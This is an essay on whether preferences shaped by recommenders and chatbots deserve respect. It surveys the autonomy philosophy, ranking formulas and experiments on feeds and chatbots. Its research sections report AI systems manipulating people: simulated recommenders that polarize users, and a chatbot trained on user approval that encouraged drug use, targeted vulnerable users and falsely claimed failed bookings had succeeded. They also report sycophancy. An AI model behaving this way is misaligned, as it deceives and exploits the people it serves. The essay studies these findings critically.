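# Do preferences shaped by AI systems deserve to be respected?

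## What it means for a preference to have authority

People's tastes, opinions, goals and attachments have always come partly from their surroundings, which now include AI systems. Recommenders select and order what each user of a service sees or hears. Chatbots answer questions about subjects such as taxes and wars, and many people use companion AI, a chatbot designed for a continuing personal relationship. Some users come to want things they did not want before. A preference is AI-shaped if the person would not have it, or would hold it much less strongly, had an AI system not acted as it did. This definition covers only what caused the preference and leaves open its normative authority, which is its claim to count, either as a guide to the person's own good or as a reason for other people to act.

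The word "preference" is used broadly here. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which calls for a new science of how AI systems change what people want, defines a preference as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. Economists often use the word more narrowly, to mean a choice of one option over another. That definition works for the songs a listener skips, but poorly for her views on the tax system or her fondness for a friend.

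Here are three invented examples. A woman grew up listening to guitar bands. Her music feed began mixing in ambient electronic pieces. She gradually skipped fewer of them, and two years later she plays little else and pays to hear it live. A voter opposed a plan to charge drivers for entering his city. After discussing it with a chatbot on several evenings and taking in its arguments and figures, he now plans to vote for it. Another woman downloaded a companion app out of boredom and now talks to it every night. The app stores what she tells it about her sister and her job interviews and brings it up later. Her friends think she should delete the app. She wants to keep it, but she wouldn't if it had worked differently.

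None of the three feels pushed into their preference. If a friend asked why they had it, the listener would talk about the music, the voter about traffic, and the companion user about how much better her evenings are.

### What people use preferences for

Whether preferences shaped by AI systems deserve respect depends on how someone intends to use them. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, observes that philosophers give preferences an important role in morality, the personal good and political justice, and a preference fit for one of these roles may be unfit for another.

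People most commonly use a preference as evidence of what someone will enjoy. A friend buying a record for the listener will choose an ambient one because that is what the listener prefers. Some philosophers go further and hold that getting what one wants is itself part of a good life, at least for wants of the right sort. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, calls a preference "authentic" if and only if satisfying it makes the person's life go better, which implies that satisfying her other preferences does her no good in itself.

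A preference can also be a claim on how others behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, someone who declares authority over a part of her own life denies that anyone else may control what she does there unless she authorizes it. The claim doesn't depend on her being wise. The companion user's friends may argue with her, but they may not take her phone and delete the app.

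Preferences also have authority in voting, where each one counts equally. A newer use of preferences is as a target for AI systems. Franklin and colleagues cite the AI researcher Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. They call any such project futile unless its designers acknowledge that AI can change those preferences.

The voter's preference can have authority in one of these uses and lack it in another. Suppose the chatbot won him over with a false figure for how many hospital admissions the charge would prevent. His support for the charge is then poor evidence of what would be good for him or for the city, and a friend who knew about the error would discount it. As a vote, his preference still counts in full and binds everyone else, because election officials should not weigh ballots according to how voters formed their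 opinions. His friend may correct the figure, and probably should, but she may not hide his polling card.

### Four families of test

Most of the relevant philosophy is about autonomy, or self-government. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, grants that no person is self-made and that any explanation of our values has to mention the influences on us. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* concludes that if autonomy meant creating one's desires from nothing, nobody would be autonomous. An outside origin is therefore no objection to a preference, since all preferences come at least partly from outside. Philosophers have looked for something that separates the harmless outside influences from the harmful ones, and their proposals fall into four groups.

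On the endorsement test, a preference has authority if the person accepts it on reflection. The idea goes back to Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires, or second-order desires. His best-known example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he disowns. The test need not require much actual reflection. Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) describes a woman with gifts for both genetics and the piano who goes into cancer research without ever weighing the two careers. She still endorses her choice, because she knew the alternatives and could have explained her decision if asked.

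The standard difficulty with the endorsement test comes from Marilyn Friedman, whose example Colburn retells. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Under the endorsement test, her wish to be obedient has authority because it is the higher of the two, yet most people who hear the case feel that her reluctance to wash the dishes is what is really hers. Her endorsement was itself formed in a bad way, by her upbringing. Requiring her to endorse that endorsement doesn't help, because the same doubt arises one level higher. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats this "regress" objection as the point on which versions of the theory divide.

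Colburn himself makes a more basic complaint, questioning why the higher-order attitude should be the one with authority at all. Franklin and colleagues are sympathetic to meta-preferences (preferences about which preferences to have, or about how they may change), but even they think a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. Someone who loves football but mildly wishes she cared less about it still has reason to go to the match.

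Friedman's case suggests a historical test: a preference has authority if the person does not reject the process that formed it, or would not reject it on learning of it. Christman's version, which Mele (1993) sets out in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*, has three conditions. The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. And her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. A man who looks back on how he came to love gardening can find nothing to object to if it was through Saturdays with his grandmother, but he may well object if he discovers that a stage hypnotist caused it.

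Christman has a good argument that something like this is necessary. A sufficiently thorough manipulator could give a person desires that fit together perfectly, and could even manage the person's entire life this way. Someone who inspected only the person's present state of mind would find nothing wrong.

A historical test can be too strict. *Autonomy and History*, a later article on how a desire becomes one's own, argues that many fully autonomous desires lack proper origins. Plenty of people took up running to impress somebody, or went into law because a parent nagged, and would have resisted the influence at the time if they had seen it clearly. They now run or practice law for reasons of their own. The test can also be too lax. Mele notes that Christman's rationality condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed, so a desire that developed acceptably could pass even if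 the person no longer thinks rationally about it. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted the condition to cover the present as well.

Another approach is to judge certain ways of forming preferences as bad, whatever the person thinks of them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the usual starting point. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. His preference has adjusted to what he can get, and philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Elster thought this kind of adjustment was bad for autonomy, but he did not object to what he called character planning, in which a person sees the limits on her options and deliberately trains herself to want things within them.

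Adaptation and planning both fit wants to possibilities, so Elster needed a way to distinguish them, and Colburn argues that he never found one. The difference can't be that adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious, because hunger and sleepiness also arise without any decision and nobody thinks they threaten self-government. It also can't be that higher-order preferences shape wants in planning while mere drives shape them in adaptation, because Friedman's obedient wife may have acquired her higher-order wish through a sour-grapes process, in a society that offered independent women very little.

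Colburn's replacement rests on a definition of autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. Covert influence undermines that deciding. In his sense, an influence is covert when it could explain the preference only if it stayed hidden from the person. His main illustration, borrowed from Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice-cream during a film. In the interval people want ice-cream because of the advertisements, but each of them would cite the flavor or the heat. If the manager confesses, some of the audience will find their own reasons for wanting ice-cream, and those reasons will then explain the want. Others will repudiate the want and be left with an unwelcome craving. In neither group are the advertisements still the full explanation of a preference that the person sincerely holds.

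The fox is in the same position, because he could not keep believing the grapes were sour if he saw that he believed it only because they were out of reach. Hunger is different, because a person can know that low blood sugar is causing it and still want lunch. Colburn also allows, in a footnote, that someone might openly decide to change and then have an expert change her by covert methods, much as a smoker might go to a hypnotist. That still counts as character planning, since nobody hid the decision from her.

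Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that the argument fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences that arise covertly. The man in the cinema, for example, may enjoy his ice-cream as much as he ever has. Because of the flashed frames, he was not the full author of his want, but it takes a further argument to show that the want is a bad guide for him. Colburn admits that his case will not persuade anyone who understands autonomy differently or thinks it unimportant. The mechanism test seems strongest as a complaint against the cinema.

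The remaining family of tests concerns what the preference is for. Some things are bad to want, however the desire arose. A man with an ordinary upbringing and a clear head might want, on full reflection, his neighbor's business to fail so that he can watch. He passes the other tests, but few people would think his preference gives anyone any reason to help him.

The difficulty with judging preferences by their content is who decides which ones are bad. Respectable people in 1950 would have counted same-sex love among them. Christman, whose own account places no limit on what an autonomous person may want, raises a related objection to the proposal that a desire should count as a person's own when there are objectively good reasons for her to identify with it. He thinks this would disconnect autonomy from the decisions and judgments of real people. His objection seems right about autonomy,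 but it is less clear that it settles which preferences other people have reason to help satisfy. For that narrower purpose, a test of content seems hard to avoid.

### Wrongful production and the authority of the result

Judging whoever produced a preference is different from judging the preference itself, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a father wants a mathematician in the family. He falsely tells his ten-year-old daughter that the other children find her dull, and he is warm to her only when she wins prizes. She works at mathematics out of fear and loneliness. At thirty-five she is a number theorist. She knows what her father did and is still angry about it. She also loves the subject, for the reasons other number theorists give, and would be lost without it.

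The father wronged her, and her later happiness does not excuse him. But it would be bizarre to tell her that mathematics is not really her interest, or that her university may ignore her wish to continue because of what happened when she was ten. Christman's test gives the wrong result if applied to how the desire began, since she would have resisted if she had understood. Colburn's test handles her case better, because once she knows about the lie and can give her own reasons for continuing, the lie no longer explains why she does.

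*Autonomy and History* discusses Mikhail Valdman's theory that a desire's origins are irrelevant, and that it becomes a person's own when she deliberately decides it is worth keeping and acting on. The article rejects this as too demanding as well, since people never deliberate about many of the desires that are plainly theirs. The decision itself can also be manipulated. Christman warns that conditioning may be so strong that the victim still identifies with her desires after she learns where they came from. If the father had also trained his daughter to feel sick with guilt whenever she doubted mathematics, her approval at thirty-five would show very little. So it matters whether she could have decided otherwise. A mathematician's approval of her work is better evidence if she has tried other work and can say what is tedious about her own than if she cannot bear to consider the question.

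Authority is also a matter of degree. Colburn writes of the *extent* to which a person decides for herself, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people develop the capacity for critical reflection to different degrees and that manipulation or social conditioning can interfere with it. A suspect origin can therefore lower a preference's weight without bringing it to zero. The man in the cinema will be disappointed if the ice-cream runs out, and this gives the seller a small reason to fetch more, even if the projectionist caused his desire for it.

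We can give a dubious preference less weight for some purposes but not for others. Someone guessing what would make a friend happy can give it half its normal weight, but a ballot is either counted or not. A competent adult's claim to run her own life falls between these cases but is closer to the ballot. Her friends don't gain half a right to delete her app by showing that half of her attachment to it has a dubious source.

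### Is "adaptive" the name of a fault?

All this casts doubt on treating adaptive preferences as inherently problematic. Dorsey takes no stand on whether the usual examples are problematic, but he claims that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. A woman of forty who once wanted to dance professionally and now prefers teaching children to dance has fitted her wants to her options, and most people would call that growing up. When an adaptive preference does seem bad, as the obedient wife's does, the fault usually lies elsewhere, such as in what her upbringing did to her judgment or in the servility of what she wants, and it would be just as bad in a preference that had not adapted to anything.

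Philosophers who still want to single out some adaptive preferences as bad have had to find the fault elsewhere. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many preferences others have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational, and it sorts the good from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them, which is close to the endorsement test. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, which answers Dorsey directly, locates the fault in an error of reasoning in which some people change the meaning of the reasons that support their new preference. The fox would make this error if "sour" had once described a taste and had come to mean something like "not for me". Both proposals may well identify real defects, but a hasty appraisal or a change in a word's meaning is a defect in any preference, so neither proposal gives much support to the view that adaptation itself is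 the problem. "AI-shaped", like "adaptive", describes where a preference came from, so a critic who wants to discount the listener's taste or the companion user's attachment still has to say what is wrong with it.

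## How systems trained on people's reactions come to change what people want

A critic who wants to discount the listener's taste for ambient music needs to know how the software produced it. Probably nobody at the company cared whether she liked ambient music. Engineers trained a system on people's reactions, such as plays, skips and ratings, so that it would get more good ones. The system can do that by giving people more of what they already like or by changing what they like, and the reactions alone don't show which happened.

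### How a recommender fills a screen

Companies treat their recommenders as trade secrets, but the general design is public. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes four stages, based on company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents.

In the first stage, moderation, automated filters remove posts that break the platform's rules or mark them for demotion later. Unlike the later stages, which are personalized, this one usually treats all users alike.

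Candidate generation then cuts the pool down to about 500 items that this user might want. The pool can contain billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), so the method has to use little computation per item. For this step, YouTube's homepage uses roughly a small, less accurate version of its ranking model.

In the ranking stage each candidate gets a score. Models that engineers have trained on past behavior predict how likely this user is to like the post, comment on it or share it. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Thorburn and colleagues give an illustrative formula, which Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces with its numbers:

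Score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P is a predicted probability, and dwell time is how long the user will look at the post. The last three terms penalize kinds of content the platform wants less of.

Suppose either of two posts about the road charge could go at the top of the voter's feed. In one, a local reporter explains how the charge would work. In the other, a furious user claims the charge will close the children's hospital. The predictions below are invented, and dwell time is in minutes.

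| | Weight | Reporter's explanation | Furious post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| **Score** | | **2.16** | **1.10** |

The furious post would win by 3.80 to 2.46 on reactions alone, mainly because the voter is more likely to share it. The penalties reverse the order, but they depend on the platform recognizing the post as low-quality news and clickbait. If its classifiers had put the chance of low-quality news at 0.05 and of clickbait at 0.02, the furious post would have scored 2.95 and ranked first. The formula has no term for what the voter will think of the road charge afterwards.

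Re-ranking, the last stage, adjusts the order so that similar posts don't fill the screen. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalizes successive posts from the same author.

Some people who work on these systems think that outsiders make too much of engagement, the industry's word for clicks, likes, shares and similar reactions. A group that includes Instagram policy staff points out in Lawfare that recommenders also use other signals, such as answers to user surveys. The group has a stake in this, but Thorburn and colleagues agree that no real platform ranks by engagement alone. But survey answers are also reactions, and a system can improve them by changing the people who give them.

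### A loop of correct predictions

Suppose a listener has a 0.55 probability of liking a jazz song and a 0.45 probability of liking a pop song. In each round, the system plays one song from the genre with the higher predicted score, and hearing it raises her probability of liking songs in that genre by 0.02. The system plays jazz in round one, which raises jazz to 0.57, so it plays jazz again in round two. After ten rounds, her probability of liking a jazz song is 0.75, and for a pop song it is still 0.45.

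In each round she was more likely to enjoy jazz, as the system predicted, so an auditor who compared its predictions with her reactions would find no errors. Yet the system's choice of songs widened the gap between the genres from 0.10 to 0.30. Another listener with the same starting tastes, who hears five songs of each genre, ends at 0.65 for jazz and 0.55 for pop, so the gap stays at 0.10. If the system had played the first listener only pop, perhaps because of a mistake in her first week, she would have ended up preferring pop.

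The figure of 0.02 is made up, and real listeners get bored, which would slow the loop or even reverse it. But the psychological premise is credible. Franklin and colleagues describe behavior and preference as causes of each other, with behavior often coming first. It is also hard to say how much of the final gap the system caused, because without it she would not have had equal exposure. She might, for example, have listened to a radio station that only played pop. The right baseline is how her preferences would have developed with no recommender.

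### Side effects and incentives

In the jazz loop, the listener's tastes changed as a side effect of hearing the songs. The system was not rewarded for changing them, and it would have played the same songs in the same order if they had been fixed.

A clickbait headline such as "You won't believe what this doctor found in her rice" makes readers want to know the answer and gets the click a few seconds later. A system that aims only at the next click will favor such headlines without any planning, because the influence and the reward occur in a single interaction. A short-sighted objective can therefore still reward influence that works quickly.

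An objective with a longer horizon can reward slower changes in preference. Suppose each pop song raised the listener's liking for pop by 0.05, while each jazz song still raised her liking for jazz by 0.02. She is still more likely to like jazz in round one, so a system that maximizes the next reaction will play jazz throughout and collect 6.4 likes on average over ten rounds. Playing only pop would collect 6.75. A system that maximizes the ten-round total will therefore play only pop, which she likes less at first, and raise her liking for it to 0.95. Over seven rounds or fewer, playing only jazz would collect more likes.

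Clickbait and the pop campaign both involve an influence incentive, meaning that the system's best-scoring behavior works by changing what users want. The jazz loop has no such incentive, although it also leaves the listener with a taste she would not otherwise have had. This difference matters when judging the result, since the system played jazz because the listener liked it but chose pop for its effect on the listener's taste.

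### Simulated recommenders that learned to change their users

Early research on influence incentives used very simple simulated worlds. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems whose designers believed them to be safely short-sighted. They call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if it were absent. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click gains nothing by reshaping its users for next month, so the incentive to reshape them stays hidden. They investigated whether changing the training method could reveal it.

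In one of their tests, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gains it half a point now, but cooperating gains it a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from the current round should defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. They then added an outer loop, which trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs now cooperated, though the reward was unchanged, because the outer loop had favored copies that were benefiting from their own earlier moves.

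They found something similar in a toy news recommender. With the outer loop, its predictions improved faster, and its users' interests drifted faster and further. They stress that they had built the drift in, since showing an article always increased interest in its topic, but they showed that a technical change to the training could make the drift larger. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time.

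This may bear on real platforms. Thorburn and colleagues report that some companies let an algorithm choose the ranking weights to maximize a broader measure such as retention (whether users keep coming back). That algorithm is an outer loop around a short-sighted ranker. But Krueger and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and an outer loop that adjusts a handful of weights can change the system much less than one that chooses among whole copies of a model.

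Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied long horizons directly. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time, and Facebook had begun to use it by then. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations not affected later preferences. By that definition, the pop campaign is tampering and the jazz loop is not.

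The researchers trained a simple recommender to choose between left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles, with 30 recommendations per user. A strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on either of the others. Simplifying findings from research on social media, they assumed that articles from the opposing side made partisan users more partisan. The recommender learned to spend about the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on. It then showed partisan users mostly articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks but hardened their views. In the second half, it showed them articles from their own side, which they were now more likely to click on. It had no way to polarize centrists, so it showed them what they already preferred.

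The tampering brought in few extra clicks. A crude rule that picked sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful one got about as many. Training still settled on the manipulative strategy every time the authors ran it. This is a good reason not to assume that a system will leave people alone when influencing them brings it little benefit. It is much weaker evidence about real feeds, because the training population had only five simulated users and the authors had written the rule for how users polarize, which the recommender exploited. The authors themselves call the environment highly abstracted.

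Later work has extended these results to chatbots, but still with simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, also tried rewarding a chatbot over up to ten steps of conversation. Training became unstable, and harmful behavior did not rise much above what they had found with one or two steps. So the case for slow, strategic reshaping of users rests on theory and toy models. The evidence for quicker influence is better and includes at least one episode in a deployed product.

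### Training chatbots on approval

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text using an enormous collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Next, in preference training, people compare answers and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they chose. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which developers first train a second model to predict people's judgments and then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly.

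People who rate an answer know whether it pleased them, but they often don't know whether it was true, and they can't know how following it will turn out. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that such ratings capture immediate satisfaction and miss effects that build up over months of use. Clickbait exploits a similar weakness. If a man asks whether to put his savings into a food truck, an enthusiastic answer may well get a better rating than a sensible one.

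Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which preference training makes it worse: flattering answers must be overrepresented among the high-scoring answers the model already produces. Suppose 30 of every 100 answers about the food truck flatter the man. Training toward high scores will make flattery more common if 50 of every 100 top-scoring answers flatter him, and rarer if only 20 do.

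This has happened outside the laboratory, in a product used by the public. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for users' well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its chatbot too flattering. The episode does not show how many users came to want anything different.

Flattery usually starts from something the user already thinks, but it can still shape a preference. A man who was half inclined to buy a food truck may be set on it after a week of encouragement from an AI system, and the system will then have shaped his resolve even though the idea was his.

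Williams and colleagues studied what would happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained for safety, and used other language models to play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot toward replies that got a thumbs up and away from the others. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: a therapy chat, travel booking, advice on a risky choice such as whether to try smoking, and political questions.

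Within a few rounds, the chatbot encouraged drug use and theft in users who were tempted by them. It left out the dangers when advising undecided users, and it agreed with political views however extreme. When the booking software failed, it often claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A traveler who no longer wants the trip won't complain about the missing ticket, so here the chatbot had learned to make someone easier to satisfy within a conversation of only two steps.

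Not all real users would reward bad advice, so in the therapy setting the researchers reduced the share who did, eventually to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from the information it had about them and encouraged their worst plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. The prompts described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, but the researchers report that the effect persisted without that description.

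The researchers' attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying but still talked people out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change, and they showed none in the version where 2% of users were vulnerable.

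The experiment used simulated users, not real people, and the authors admit that some of the simulated feedback is unlike what real users would give. They argue that a small minority of users is enough, which seems fair for a service with millions of them. The experiment doesn't show whether real people in that minority would press thumbs up at the moments that teach a chatbot to exploit them.

### How much of the flattery comes from approval

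Recent studies give only limited evidence that people who compare answers clearly favor agreement, or that models become much more agreeable once preference training begins. We would expect both if approval were the main source of sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the human judgments and counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user needed correcting, since agreeing with someone who is right is just a correct answer. In three large sets of comparisons, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though ties were the most common result in all three. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But when users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, made unsound moral claims, the difference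 rose to 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim, raters in a set that drew them from five countries to study diverse values preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often. Whether approval teaches flattery therefore seems to depend a good deal on who gives it and how developers ask for it.

The evidence supports the second expectation less well. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. On three measures of sycophancy, the copies from just before preference training already scored at least 92% as high as those from just after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The paper attributes more of the sycophancy to pretraining and to the example answers that developers select for fine-tuning.

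Part of the disagreement may come from using "sycophancy" for two different habits. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models. Models that had only been pretrained already leaned toward an answer when the prompt included someone's claim that it was right, and more so if that person was a professor rather than an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their answers when the user merely objected. Models with further training gave up correct answers more readily, and when the user proposed a specific wrong answer, they switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right. Preference training reduced this tendency in one model family, but in another the tendency grew at every training stage.

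These stage-by-stage studies mostly used small models, and outsiders can't inspect how the big commercial chatbots were trained. Still, the results fit together fairly well, since training on approval can amplify flattery even if most of it starts elsewhere. The condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* predicts only a slight increase where raters slightly favor flattery, but where they strongly favor it, training on their approval can do real damage.

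After training, the information a chatbot has about its user also affects how readily it agrees with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of an invented user before that user's question, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation full of personal detail also raised it, even when the details were about someone else, while long impersonal text lowered it slightly. A companion app that brings up its user's sister and her job interviews uses this kind of personal detail every night.

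## What experiments show about opinions and goals formed through feeds and chatbots

Simulated users react however their programmers decide, so only studies of real people can show how much feeds and chatbots change what people want. These studies record several kinds of change. The voter who came round to the road charge might share a post in favor of it (behavior), come to think it will reduce hospital admissions (belief), want the city to adopt it (preference), or start to put clean air ahead of cheap driving whenever the two conflict (values).

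Any of these can change without the others. He might share the post to annoy his brother-in-law, or accept the hospital figure and still vote no because he drives to work. Values are the hardest to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines them as deeper principles that guide a person's judgments across situations. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to ask the same people about many subjects and ask again much later. Most studies instead measure behavior or belief, usually soon after the exposure, and some also ask about preferences.

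### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Early large experiments on feeds detected no effect on political attitudes. In a study published in 2023, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first, during the 2020 US election. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and engaged less with the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarization.

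Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that this result does not rule out an effect of the algorithm on people's opinions. The Meta experiment measured the effect of removing the algorithm. If earlier exposure had already changed people's opinions permanently, both groups would have entered the experiment with that change, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

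So they tested switching feeds in both directions on X, which in 2023 let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. That summer, they paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for an average of seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters of them had started on the algorithmic feed. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

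| After seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. The researchers also combined every question about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

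These outcomes differ in kind. Following an account is behavior, while ranking inflation or immigration as a priority expresses a preference. An opinion about the Trump investigations mixes beliefs about what prosecutors did with preferences about what they should do. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or how much warmer they felt toward one party than the other.

The accounts people follow may explain why switching to the algorithm and switching away from it had different effects. X's algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear than in the chronological feed, and posts from news organizations 58% less likely. People new to the algorithm began following conservative political activists. If they returned to the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, they would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had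 never switched.

If this explanation is right, users cannot undo the influence just by turning the algorithm off, because they still follow the activists they found through it. To get back to where they started, they would also have to unfollow those accounts, and they may not remember which ones they found on their own. They may also not want to, since they chose to follow them and may like what they post. A law requiring platforms to offer a chronological feed would therefore do more for a new user than for someone who has used the algorithm for ten years.

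But the experiment tested switching on and switching off in different people. Those who switched off had already been using the algorithmic feed, mostly because it was the default, and feeds may have less effect on people like them. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar differences, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the comparison for switching off included about 3,760 people, three times as many as the one for switching on, and a reversal of the same size would probably have shown up.

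Experiments in which people leave a platform give the explanation some support, because those people also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

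The results come from one platform in one summer and depend on what its owner wanted the algorithm to promote. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

### Changing only the hostile posts

Although X's own algorithm did not make people in that study dislike the other party more, a narrower change to the feed did so in another experiment. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from the summer of 2024 in which Democrats and Republicans who used X installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model scored every political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence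 and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes, and about a tenth of what participants normally saw met that standard.

1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment. For the first three days, the extension didn't change anyone's feed. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

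After a week on X, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. The version published in Science in November 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, describes the shift as two points and compares it to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party. A week's effect can match three years of national change partly because the national average moves slowly.

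Warmth toward a group is a liking, so it counts as a preference in the broad sense. The change in warmth was still there a day later, but the experiment did not measure it after that, so it does not show how long the change lasted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad while scrolling, and those who saw more reported feeling angrier and sadder, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

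About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience on X. They also showed no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on the site. A recommender could therefore make people feel colder toward the other party as a side effect, as in the jazz loop, without its engineers seeing anything unusual in the metrics they normally track. For the same reason, a company could probably show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement.

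### Opinions suggested by autocomplete

A writing assistant can suggest what people might say without presenting an argument, unlike a persuasive chatbot. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text on one side of the question. Another 500 people judged what opinion each post expressed, and the writers answered a survey about their own views.

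*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to say in a survey that they held that opinion. The survey matters because people might accept a suggested sentence only to finish sooner, without changing their minds. Readers may not realize that a writer's text can differ from the writer's opinion in this way. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help changes what readers take a writer to think.

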